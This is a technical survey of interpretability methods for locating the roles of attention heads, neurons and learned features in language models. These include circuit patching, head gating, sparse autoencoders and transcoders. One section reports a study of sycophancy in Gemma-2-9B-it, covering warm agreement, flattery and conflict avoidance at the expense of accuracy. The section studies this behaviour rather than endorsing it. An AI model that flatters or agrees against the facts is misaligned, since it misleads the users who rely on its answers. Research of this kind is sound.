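The method begins with pairs of prompts. The clean prompt requires the behaviour under study, and the corrupted prompt is as similar as possible but has a different answer. In indirect object identification (IOI), a standard test task, the model should complete "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to" with "Frodo". The corrupted prompt changes only the second "Bilbo" to "Frodo", which makes "Bilbo" the right answer.

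In activation patching, a researcher copies one component's activation from the corrupted run into the clean run and measures how far the probability of the correct answer falls. This takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by giving each component *c* a score:

$$s_c=\bigl(a_c(x')-a_c(x)\bigr)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_c}$$

Here $a_c(x)$ and $a_c(x')$ are the component's activations on the clean and corrupted prompts, and *L* is the log-probability of the correct answer. A component scores highly if its activation differs between the two prompts and *L* is sensitive to that difference.

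The estimate is poor where the gradient is close to zero, because a large change in the activation could still affect the output. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) therefore averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean prompts. Relevance patching (RelP) still multiplies the change in activation by a gradient, but changes how that gradient is computed, for example by treating attention weights as constants.

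A component that does the same thing on the original and corrupted prompts scores zero, even if the model depends on it. The choice of corrupted prompt therefore partly determines the circuit. Li and Subramani use three multiple-choice tasks and corrupt all of them by reordering the options so that a different letter is correct. The circuits may overlap for this reason even when the questions are unrelated.

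These scores determine each task's circuit. Researchers usually measure the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of components in both divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits that each contain a random tenth of a model's components would have an index of about 0.05.

Overlap alone doesn't show whether the shared components matter, so the last step is cross-ablation: remove task B's circuit and measure accuracy on task A. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the resulting drop in accuracy and there are *n* tasks, the specificity gap for task A is

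$$\text{gap}(A)=\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

A gap near zero means that removing A's own circuit harms A no more than removing another task's circuit does.

### Components recur but are not specific, neurons the reverse

Li and Subramani applied this procedure to two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a task about the colours of objects, and the easy and challenging halves of a set of school science questions. They used 1,000 examples per task to find the circuits and another 200 to measure accuracy. The five models, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, have 2 to 4 billion parameters.

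The table shows results for circuits built from the top tenth of components or neurons. Reuse is the share of an example's own circuit that belongs to the task circuit. Necessity is how much more accuracy the model loses from removing the task circuit than from removing a random set of the same size, as a fraction of its normal accuracy.

| Units | Attribution method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
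|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

A model uses much the same whole components for every example of a task, but it also uses them for other tasks. Each task has its own circuit of neurons, but that circuit contains only a very small fraction of the neurons the model uses for any single example. Mean ablation gave the same pattern.

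MLP blocks account for much of the overlap between component circuits. The Gemma models have 234 components, including 26 MLP blocks, so a circuit made of the top tenth has 24 components. Under EAP-IG, more than nine in ten members of the Gemma circuits are MLP blocks. Any two of these circuits therefore share most of their members, with Jaccard indices between 0.62 and 1. Removing one of them also removes almost every MLP block in the model, which is likely to damage most tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six circuits all share 14 of the model's 28 MLP blocks but only 3 of its 672 heads.

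Those three heads appear to do general work. One mostly attends to the first token in the text, which serves as an attention sink. Another sends 74 percent of its attention to the body of the prompt, concentrating on digits in addition problems and names in IOI. These attention patterns come from 16 prompts per task, so they don't establish that the heads' role is general.

The near-zero gap is weaker evidence about heads than it seems, because the main experiments remove heads and MLP blocks together, and the blocks could be responsible for most of the damage. Li and Subramani also ran a more informative test, removing only the components that are in one task's circuit but not in another's. These removals usually harmed other tasks at least as much as the task whose circuit contained the components. Addition was the exception, since removing the components exclusive to it reduced accuracy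 by 95 percent on addition but only 25 percent on the other tasks.

IOI was an exception among the neuron circuits because removing its circuit left accuracy on IOI unchanged. An experiment with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B suggests why. Removing the 256 features that recur across IOI examples also had no effect on accuracy, but removing each example's own top features made the correct name at least 160,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that determine the name differ between examples.

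This is another possible explanation for the low reuse among neurons. A neuron that responds to particular names will drop out of the set of components in use when the names change, even if the model applies the same rule to every sentence. Low reuse is therefore weak evidence that a task has no common mechanism.

Feature circuits otherwise resembled neuron circuits. Mean reuse in Gemma-2-2B was 17.3 percent for features and 9.4 percent for neurons, with most of the difference coming from addition. The specificity gaps were almost equal, at 28.3 percent of normal accuracy for features and 29.7 percent for neurons. Feature circuits were about a tenth of the size, averaging 226 features against 2,242 neurons. Using a dictionary four times larger did not raise reuse. But these features describe the residual stream after each layer, so they do not show how any one head or MLP block divides its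 work.

The two attribution methods agreed poorly about which components matter. Their circuits for the same task had a mean Jaccard index of 0.23, whereas EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56, so changing the method altered a circuit more than changing the task did. Ablating RelP's component circuits harmed the model only slightly more than ablating random sets, and the average gap of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models. The contrast between components and neurons holds under both methods, but a head's membership in a single circuit is poor evidence that it has a role in the task.

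### Shared components and shared algorithms

An earlier study, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), took shared components as a sign that two tasks share an algorithm. It compared the GPT-2 Medium circuits for IOI and Colored Objects, a task whose prompt lists three objects and their colours, then asks for the colour of one. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78 percent) were in both.

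Merullo and colleagues found that in both tasks, some heads detect a word that occurs twice, and "mover heads" near the end of the model copy a word from the context into the prediction. The tasks differ in how the repeated word guides the copying. In IOI, "inhibition heads" steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, while in Colored Objects, other heads direct them towards the object being asked about.

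The inhibition heads were active in the Colored Objects task, although they were outside its circuit. They spread their signal over all the colour words, so the signal did not help the model select one. A head can therefore perform the same role in two tasks but be missing from one task's circuit because its output does not help with that task.

This observation led the researchers to adjust four heads in the middle layers of GPT-2 Medium to act as they do in IOI. The model's accuracy on Colored Objects questions rose from 49.6 percent to 93.7 percent, and the later heads responded as expected from the IOI circuit. This is much better evidence for a common algorithm than the 78 percent overlap, because a prediction from one task was confirmed in another.

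Li and Subramani found substantial overlap even between addition and science questions, which have no obvious algorithm in common. The same overlap would appear if both tasks simply needed some general service, such as mapping tokens into a useful form. Three kinds of evidence can help to distinguish these cases:

- **Damage to unrelated tasks.** If removing the shared heads harms every task about equally, they probably provide a general service. If it harms only tasks that involve copying from a list, a common copying algorithm is more likely.
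- **Exchange between tasks.** A researcher can take a head's activation in one task and insert it in another. If the head represents "copy the second item" in both, the model should copy the second item in the new prompt too.
- **Directions inside the head.** Two tasks that use the same head through unrelated directions share a component but probably not a mechanism.

Different circuits can also carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) varied how common the tokens were in a simple copying task and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and had a different structure. But connections found only for one frequency band also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance,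 and the researchers could exchange activations between bands.

Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to copy from the prompt under one cue and answer from memory under another, to check that their tests could detect a real difference. The tests found both structural and functional differences in these models. The researchers did not look for specialisation within components, so a head used for all the frequency bands could still process them differently.

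### Heads whose effects depend on other heads

Removing one fixed set of components gives incomplete evidence if heads can substitute for one another. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) examined this by multiplying every head's output by an adjustable gate between 0 and 1. They trained all the gates together to improve the model's predictions on a task, while keeping the model's weights fixed.

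A gate might finish near 1 because its head helps or only because nothing pushed it down. Nam and colleagues therefore trained the gates twice from the same starting point, once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0. The gate ends near 1 both times if the head helps, ends near 0 both times if the head interferes, and follows the push if the head is irrelevant.

They repeated this with ten random seeds for each of three tasks in four Llama 3 models. Across the tasks, 84 percent of heads helped or interfered in at least one run, but few did so consistently. The share of heads that helped in every run was no more than 1.5 percent on syntax questions and between 18.3 and 38.3 percent on mathematics problems.

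Nam and colleagues conclude that a head's function depends on which other heads are active. But redundancy could explain much of the variation even if no head has several roles. If either of two heads can copy a name, one run may keep the first and another the second. Either way, a head that looks irrelevant in one circuit may be essential in another. The faster search for task-specific heads in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) does not estimate interactions between heads, so it could miss this kind of dependence.

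Gates can also test whether two parts of a task use different heads. For example, either ten examples or a written instruction can prompt a model to produce antonyms. Nam and colleagues trained one set of gates on five word tasks to preserve the model's performance with one prompt format while destroying it with the other, then tested the gates on a sixth task.

When the task was to make singular nouns plural, gates that removed the ability to follow instructions reduced accuracy on instruction prompts from 98 percent to zero, while accuracy with examples fell only to 92 percent. Removing the ability to learn from examples also cut accuracy on instruction prompts, from 98 to 21 percent. Performance with examples survived the removal of instruction following in four of the six tasks, and performance with instructions survived the removal of learning from examples in three. Switching off whole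 heads can therefore partly separate the two abilities. Where it fails to, the abilities may share heads that researchers would have to split, but the gates may also have transferred poorly to a new task.

### One hub for three forms of sycophancy

Different forms of one behaviour can share heads even more closely. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They used persona instructions to induce three forms in Gemma-2-9B-it: agreement out of warmth, flattery to win approval, and agreement to avoid conflict. The model responded to the same 948 situations under each persona.

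The researchers ablated all 96 heads in six layers, one at a time. For 26 heads, ablation disrupted the warm form more than flattery or conflict avoidance. No head was selective for either of those two, which relied on a common group of heads. Even the warm form was not very localised, since removing its most important heads together disrupted less than 5 percent of the layer's causal effect.

In the residual stream, by contrast, flattery had the most concentrated representation. Jain and colleagues identified the directions that best described how each form differed from a neutral persona. Adding the difference along eight of these directions to neutral runs reproduced 98 percent of the behavioural shift for flattery, 86 percent for warmth and 40 percent for conflict avoidance. So a behaviour can have a compact representation without any head specific to it, and looking only for selective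 heads would have missed the clearest distinction.

Personas are an artificial way to produce sycophancy, and the differences between its forms could partly reflect the wording of the instructions. The forms could still be told apart with 96.7 percent accuracy at layer 18 when situations alone induced them. However, the comparison of attention heads covers only one model and depends on which six layers the researchers chose.

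### Graded specificity in GPT-2 small

In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared twelve tasks in GPT-2 small using the directions inside components. Their method needs no corrupted prompts. For each task, they took 100 examples with five paraphrases each and calculated gradients, which measure how small changes to the weights would affect the model's error. They averaged the gradients over paraphrases, found the directions that accounted for most of the variation, and kept the part of those directions belonging to each head. A head that mattered for several tasks therefore had one subspace per task.

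Some heads in the first three layers mattered for every task. More specialised heads appeared from layer 7 onwards. Six of the seven units that the method classed as specific to indirect object identification (IOI) belonged to a circuit that earlier researchers had found by patching.

Some heads were more specific to a task than others. Zhang and colleagues tested each head by restricting the residual stream to directions associated with it and measuring the change in the model's preference for the correct answer. The directions for head 11 in layer 8 raised this preference by 0.40 for naming a country's capital and by 0.27 for naming a person's country, but also by 0.42 on a gender bias task. Head 11 in layer 10 was more specific, with a reliable effect on only one task about people, but the effect was small (0.05).

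Two heads associated with numerical comparison raised the preference by 0.32 and 0.40 on two versions of that task but lowered it by 0.50 on indirect object identification (IOI). A head that is useful in only one family of tasks can therefore still be harmful in others.

These results seem to support specialised heads more than Li and Subramani's do, but the two sets of results are compatible. Zhang and colleagues weighted heads by the directions they use, while Li and Subramani counted each component as either in a circuit or not. The two studies also used different models, tasks and causal tests.

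### Fitting a subspace for each task inside a head

Attention heads may not be the best units for dividing up a network's work. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) compared the real heads of a vision transformer with random groups of the same dimensions. Causal contributions were only slightly more concentrated in particular heads than in particular random groups, and the difference was well within the variation across images. Individual dimensions were much more selective.

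To see whether two tasks use different parts of one head, researchers can fit a subspace to its output for each task. The simplest way is with principal components:

1. Record the head's output at the position where the answer should appear, before the output matrix maps it into the residual stream. In GPT-2 small this is a vector of 64 numbers.
2. Subtract the output for a matching corrupted or neutral prompt.
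3. Find the few directions that account for most of the remaining differences.

The subtraction matters because the content of a prompt can hide the effect of the task. In the sycophancy study, residual stream vectors for two personas in the same situation had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Standard PCA also removes the average difference. The analysis should keep this difference because it may be the signal the task depends on.

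Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues developed, chooses directions by their effect on the model's answer. Suppose a head helps to copy a name. The base prompt has the answer "Matthew" and the source prompt has the answer "Alice". If the columns of $U$ are *k* orthogonal directions of length one, a researcher can replace only that part of the head's output:

$$h'=h_{\text{base}}+UU^{\top}\bigl(h_{\text{source}}-h_{\text{base}}\bigr)$$

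Training adjusts $U$ until the model answers "Alice" whenever it receives the source values along these directions. If this also works with new names and sentences, the subspace probably carries the name to copy. The test on new prompts is essential because choosing eight directions in a 64-dimensional space means fitting 448 free parameters. A more constrained alternative is to learn one mask per task over the singular directions of the head's weights.

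Once each task has a subspace, one can calculate how much the subspaces overlap and compare the result with chance. Fitting the same task twice, on separate halves of its prompts, gives a practical upper limit for the overlap. If the subspaces fitted to the two halves overlap by only 0.6, an overlap of 0.5 between tasks is close to the highest one could expect to measure.

How easily an overlap exceeds chance depends on the space in which researchers measure it. Zhang and colleagues compared their subspaces with random ones of the same dimension in the space of a head's value and output weights, which has 98,304 dimensions in GPT-2 small. A subspace from 100 examples has at most 100 dimensions, so chance overlap is no more than about 0.001. Almost any regularity common to two sets of gradients would produce more overlap than that. An overlap above chance in this space therefore shows that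 the gradients have something in common, but it may have little to do with either task.

### Shared variance and shared causation

Overlap between principal components has a further problem, which a better chance level can't solve. Suppose a head writes strongly along a direction *u* in two tasks, A and B, but later layers don't use *u* to choose the answer in either. The head also writes more weakly along *a* in task A and *b* in task B, and these directions determine the answers. All three directions are at right angles to one another.

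The first two principal components are then *u* and *a* for task A, and *u* and *b* for task B. The two subspaces overlap by 0.5, sixteen times the chance level in a 64-dimensional head. The roles are still fully separable, because removing *a* affects only task A, removing *b* affects only task B, and removing *u* changes neither answer.

The opposite error is also possible. If both tasks depend on a low-variance direction that falls below the cut-off, their principal components may not overlap at all, even though removing that direction would break both tasks.

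The sycophancy study shows that variance can be a poor guide to causal effect in a real model. The directions with the most variance were nearly parallel across the three forms of sycophancy, and the forms differed in directions with less variance. Adding a form's directions to a neutral run could produce the behaviour, but removing them from a sycophantic run did very little. On a scale where 0 means no more effect than removing random directions and 1 means as much effect as deleting the layer's whole output, removal scored 0.063 for warmth, 0.008 for flattery and 0.012 for conflict avoidance.

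Jain and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. They removed the directions at only one layer and only at the last token, and the persona instructions remained in the prompt, where later layers could still use them. Adding the directions was therefore a good way to induce the behaviour, but the model could also produce it by other routes. Both experiments were needed, because adding the directions alone would have exaggerated their importance and removing them alone would have hidden it.

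Cross-ablation can directly test whether two tasks use separate subspaces of a single head's output. A researcher removes task A's subspace from the output and measures performance on both tasks, then does the same with task B's subspace, using random subspaces of equal dimension as a control. If each removal harms only its own task, the roles are separable in the head's output. If each removal harms both tasks, the tasks may depend on common directions. If neither removal does more harm than removing a random subspace, other heads may be compensating, or the subspaces may have missed the directions the tasks use.

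Distributed alignment search allows a second test. After training a subspace on task A, the researcher can swap activation values along the same directions between prompts from task B. If the swap changes the model's answers in the predicted way, the two tasks probably use those directions to carry the same kind of information. Both tests are necessary because a swap can also change an answer through a pathway the model does not normally use, a problem called the subspace patching illusion.

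## Replacing neurons and heads with learned features

Dictionary learning starts from a network's activations on large amounts of ordinary text, so it does not depend on a choice of tasks. A researcher trains a second, wider model to reproduce those activations, or the output of a whole layer, with only a few of its many units active at a time. Each unit is a feature. If training goes well, most features have one clear meaning, and a component with several roles contributes to several features.

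### Rewriting activations with a sparse autoencoder

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Let *x* be the vector of all 512 neuron activations at one token. The encoder computes how active each feature is:

$$f(x)=\operatorname{ReLU}\bigl(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\bigr)$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of feature directions $d_i$, each of length one:

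$$\hat x=b_d+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 features, and most of the analysis used one with 4,096. Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that keeps most features at zero. Without the penalty, a wide dictionary could reproduce the activations almost perfectly using meaningless directions.

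λ trades sparsity against error. Suppose only one feature is present, with a true activation of *a*. The loss is $(a-f)^2+\lambda f$, which is smallest at $f=a-\lambda/2$. If λ is 0.4, an activation of 3 shrinks to 2.8, and any activation below 0.2 disappears. A larger λ leaves fewer active features to interpret but removes more weak ones. Many later designs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest activations, which avoids the shrinkage but still discards weak features.

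No formula gives the right value of λ or the right number of features. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of a dictionary's quality, found none that satisfied them, and relied partly on inspecting features by hand.

The neuron that responds to both citations and Korean text is in this model, and it also fires for English dialogue and HTTP requests. In the dictionary, the activation of any neuron *j* becomes a sum:

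$$x_j\approx b_{d,j}+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_{ij}$$

Features for Korean account for the neuron's activation on Korean text, and other features account for it on a citation. The neuron's roles are therefore separate terms, so a researcher can subtract one without changing the others.

But each feature also involves many other neurons. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script that had coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons, and the three largest were negative. The neuron that most closely matched the feature's activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages, while the feature was much more specific. Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98 percent where it was strongly active. In the examples shown, subtracting the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters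 and improved only its predictions of punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts. A dictionary trained on a second transformer with different initial random weights contained a very similar feature (correlation 0.91).

This is good evidence that the model uses Arabic script as a distinct signal. But the SAE splits only the neurons' outputs. It does not explain how one neuron comes to respond to both Korean and citations, because the neuron still computes its activation from a single input direction.

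Bricken and colleagues first tried to train models whose neurons have one role each, which would be simpler than splitting neurons afterwards. They illustrate why this failed using a model with a single on/off neuron that must distinguish four equally likely cases, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the next token perfectly in that case but has to guess among three options in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two options, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Language model training therefore favours the neuron with two roles, even without superposition. Dictionaries are less prone to this problem because they are trained to minimise squared error.

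### Imitating an MLP block with a transcoder

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it receives the input of an MLP block and has to predict the block's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it as

$$\text{TC}(x)=W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x)+b_{\text{dec}},\qquad z(x)=\operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}})$$

where *x* is now the vector that the block reads from the residual stream. The loss is

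$$\mathcal L=\lVert \text{MLP}(x)-\text{TC}(x)\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z(x)\rVert_1$$

Like a neuron, each transcoder feature has a reading direction and a writing direction. If one neuron responds to both Korean text and citations, the transcoder can use two features with different reading directions. The two features can also have different writing directions, because each can include the output of the other neurons that fire in its context. Features replace neurons in the description, so a transcoder splits the work of the whole block into roles but does not show which neurons perform each role.

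The main advantage over an SAE is that connections between features in different layers no longer depend on the input. If feature *i* writes along $d_i$ and feature *j* in a later layer reads along $e_j$, the direct contribution of *i* to *j* is

$$z_i(x)\,(d_i\cdot e_j)$$

Only $z_i$ changes with the text. Thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, may lie between two layers of SAE features, so an experiment on one input is weak evidence about others. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature. Patching on one prompt could establish this but wouldn't show whether English surnames activate the later feature too. The dot products, however, can be calculated for every earlier feature at once.

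The same calculation can show what activates a feature without any example text. For one feature in the first MLP block of GPT-2 small, the tokens with the largest direct effect included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to Polish and similar surnames.

In a blind test on a model with 410 million parameters, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 features from an SAE trained on the block's input. The difference is too small to favour either method. Transcoders have since become much larger. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses 163,840 features per layer. It also describes cross-layer transcoders, which read the input of one block and help predict the outputs of that block and every later one.

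### Transcoder features that copy neurons

The case for dictionaries assumes that neurons are poor units of analysis. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. They searched 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, looking for features whose reading and writing directions both matched one neuron's with a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7. The neurons in these models are gated, so the researchers treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units.

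Such neuron features were rare in the early layers of the Gemma 3 models. In the later layers, they made up from 6 percent of the dictionary in the smallest model to 37 percent in the largest, and they fired so often that they accounted for 58 to 83 percent of all feature activations.

A neuron feature is more selective than the neuron it copies. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature fired about a third as often as its neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to tell apart from unrelated text as a transcoder feature's, but its full range of activations is harder to interpret. These results suggest that the feature often keeps the neuron's main role and drops the weaker activations, where most of the neuron's other roles are.

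The other roles should then appear in the remaining features, but those are much less reliable. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights and counted the features whose directions matched in both. Increasing the dictionary from about 32,000 features to a million raised that number only from 9,800 to 22,000, and between about half and three quarters of these were neuron features. The layer has 20,480 neurons, counting each neuron's positive and negative signs separately. Almost all the features in the largest dictionary therefore depended on the random starting weights, at least by this strict criterion. In some of the transcoders, many features had barely moved from their random starting directions.

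Shabalin and Piotrowski doubt that dictionary learning can resolve superposition among the neurons of one layer, but they describe a case where it seems to help. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three neurons in layer 22 that each have several meanings. A transcoder combines two to four neurons into features that respond only to red. When such a feature is active, a neuron's activations form a cluster separate from its unrelated activations. One would expect this if other neurons distinguish that role from the neuron's other roles.

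Dictionaries also represent some specific things that no neuron does. When the researchers tested 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature activated most strongly on the right phrase in 76 percent of cases, while neurons almost never did. But the researchers are unsure whether the model itself uses these features or the transcoder has only found a regularity in the text.

The Arabic script feature, spread over 27 neurons and found again in a second model, seems to contradict these results, but the models differ greatly. Bricken and colleagues' transformer had only 512 neurons in total, while a single layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240. Superposition may well matter more where neurons are scarcer. Before training a dictionary to split a late-layer neuron in a large model, it makes sense to check whether the neuron's strong activations already have one clear meaning.

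### Dividing attention features among heads

Researchers can train the same kind of SAE on attention. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) joined the outputs of all the heads in a layer into one vector, before the output matrix mixes them. In GPT-2 small, this vector has 12 blocks of 64 numbers, one for each head. A single SAE for the whole layer can represent a feature that several heads write together, which twelve separate SAEs could not do.

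Each feature direction $d_i$ then also consists of one block per head, and the length of a block indicates how strongly that head writes the feature. The share of feature *i* that belongs to head *k* is

$$h_{i,k}=\frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_{j}\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

These shares can be lower than one might expect. If one head's block has length 1 and the other eleven have length 0.1 each, the first head's share is 1/2.1, or 48 percent, although it accounts for 90 percent of the squared length. The shares also come only from the dictionary's weights, so they don't measure how much each head contributes on a particular text. Kissane and colleagues measure each head's contribution to a feature on a given prompt by splitting the encoder's input by head.

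The SAEs for GPT-2 small had 3 to 21 active features per token, depending on the layer. Replacing a layer's real output with the SAE's reconstruction kept 76 to 99 percent of the layer's benefit to the model's predictions, measured against setting the output to zero. The researchers judged about 80 percent of the features they sampled to be interpretable.

They then read through the ten features with the highest share for each of the model's 144 heads. In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. The other 130 heads had at least two apparently different tasks, hence the estimate that about 90 percent of heads have several roles.

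The estimate depends heavily on judgement. In another eight heads, all but one or two of the ten features fit a single description, and counting those heads as single-role would lower the figure to 85 percent. The researchers also classed one head as having several roles because its ten features responded to unrelated topics, but they acknowledged that it might have one general role, promoting words related to whatever the text is about. This kind of mistake seems more likely given Luger and colleagues' later study of the answer selection head, where features from unrelated tasks may all belong to one role.

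The method can also miss roles. A head with a rare second role could easily have ten related features at the top of its list, so the 14 heads are only candidates for having a single role. Ranking features by one head's share also tends to leave out roles that several heads perform together. The figure is best read as evidence that heads with several roles were common in a small 2019 model.

Kissane and colleagues checked the method on head 2 in layer 10 (10.2) with a test that didn't use an SAE. The head's top features suggested two unrelated jobs. One was copying a digit from earlier in the text, as in a series of captions that read "Image 2/8", "Image 5/8" and so on. The other was predicting the random-looking characters at the end of a shortened web link. The researchers wrote prompts for both tasks and ablated each head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating 10.2 increased the loss most on both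 tasks.

The test confirms that the head matters for two tasks that have little in common. However, ablating a whole head can't show that the tasks use different parts of it. The researchers also compared this head only with others in the same layer.

Features can also reveal differences between heads that seem to have the same role. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5. The top features of one mostly involved matches of at least two tokens, such as continuing "A B C … A B" with "C". Kissane and colleagues tested this without the SAE by changing the earlier "A" to a random token. The first head's average attention to the token that induction would copy fell from 0.55 to 0.05, but the second head's was still 0.43. Both heads copy the token that followed an earlier match, but the first generally needs a longer match.

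### Learning a replacement for the attention layer

An SAE on head outputs takes the attention patterns as given, and its features have no fixed assignment to heads, because the mixture of heads behind a feature can vary from prompt to prompt. Researchers at Anthropic first tried to replace the attention layer with a much wider one, in which every head would have a single role. Jermyn and colleagues describe how they trained it to reproduce the original layer's output while penalising complex heads. The penalty for each head was

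$$\bigl(\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_*\,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert_*\bigr)^{\beta},\qquad \tfrac12<\beta<1$$

Here $\lVert W\rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of $W$. It grows with both the size and the rank of the matrix.

The limits on β determine what the training splits and what it keeps together. Suppose the original layer performs four unrelated jobs, each with one trigger direction and one output direction, all of strength 1. Four separate heads would have a total penalty of 4. One head doing all four jobs would have nuclear norms of 4 and 4, so at β = 0.75 its penalty would be $16^{0.75}=8$, and splitting it into four heads would lower the penalty.

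Now suppose the layer has one induction rule that matches on four directions and can copy any of four pieces of information. A single head again has a penalty of 8. Splitting the rule into one head for each combination of match and output would take 16 heads, with a penalty of 16. The penalty is lower when the rule stays whole, which in theory is what a method for separating roles should do.

The replacement layer was difficult to train. It contained heads for specific word patterns and for induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. Jermyn and colleagues suspect they had not optimised the training well, and moved on to simpler designs.

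Their next design, the multi-token transcoder, reuses the original attention patterns. An encoder computes feature activations at every token. Each feature then has a list of weights, called its head loading vector, that mixes the layer's attention patterns into one pattern for that feature. Finally, a decoder writes the result at the destination. If $A^h_{ts}$ is the attention that original head *h* pays from token *t* to token *s*, the predicted output at *t* is

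$$\hat y_t=b+\sum_i d_i\sum_{s\le t}\Bigl(\sum_h \ell_{ih}A^h_{ts}\Bigr)f_i(x_s)$$

The loadings $\ell_{ih}$ are fixed after training, so each feature has a fixed relationship to the heads. Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attended to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. Induction features relied mainly on heads already known to perform induction, and several of these features often had nearly identical loadings.

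Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), the design of He and colleagues, learns its own attention patterns. Each Lorsa unit is a small attention head that reads one direction from the tokens it attends to and writes one direction:

$$z^h_t=\sum_{s\le t}A^h_{ts}\,(w^h_v\cdot x_s),\qquad \hat y_t=\sum_{h\in\text{top }K}z^h_t\,w^h_o$$

Only the *K* units with the largest $z^h_t$ contribute at a given token. Training minimises the error in the layer's output, with no sparsity penalty.

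| Model | Original heads per layer | Lorsa units per layer | Separate QK circuits | Active units per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 96 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | about 32,000 | 256 | 128 |

Only the output side of each unit is simple. Each unit has a full-size QK circuit, which it shares with 63 other units in Pythia-160M and 127 in Llama-3.1-8B. When He and colleagues made the QK circuits smaller than those of the original heads, the error rose sharply. This leaves some doubt about whether one can understand each unit by itself.

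Lorsa finds narrower versions of known heads. In Pythia-160M, separate units complete acronyms and continue number sequences, two jobs that Gould and colleagues found together in one head of another model. In automated ratings, written descriptions predicted the units' activity about as well as they did for SAE features, with no significant difference in 15 of 24 comparisons. However, most of the units never activate, which is also true of the features in SAEs trained on attention outputs.

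### How far roles spread across heads

Researchers can use multi-token transcoders to test for attention superposition. If every role belonged to a single head, limiting each feature to one head's attention pattern should make little difference. But Jermyn and colleagues found that the restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features as the unrestricted one to reach the same error. Its features also looked worse, and more of them attended between tokens with no apparent connection.

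The researchers treat this as moderate evidence for attention superposition. The unrestricted version would probably do better even if no role were spread across heads, because a weighted mixture of patterns is more flexible than a single pattern. Many of its features attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, which no single head can do because attention weights are never negative. These features may represent real combinations that later layers use, or they may only be a convenient way to reduce the error.

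Another way to measure the spread is by how much each original head contributes to each learned unit. For the Lorsa units in Pythia-160M, He and colleagues counted how many heads were needed to account for 90 percent of each unit. About half of the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three and an eighth needed more than three. By this count, about half of the units are spread across heads, more than the quarter reported in the paper's main text.

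Not all of this spread makes the heads harder to understand. One Lorsa unit performs induction only for the word "you" and draws almost equally on two original heads, both of which are recognisable induction heads. Because either head alone is enough to identify the role, this unit is not the clear example of attention superposition that Luger and colleagues still lack.

Roles may also extend across layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained one SAE on two layers' combined value vectors (the information available for heads to copy) and compared it with two SAEs trained on one layer each. The joint SAE needed about half as many active features at the same error. They consider this significant evidence for representations that span layers. However, they chose the two layers because both had clear induction heads. If each layer independently carried the same information, one joint feature could replace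 two separate ones, which would also halve the count.

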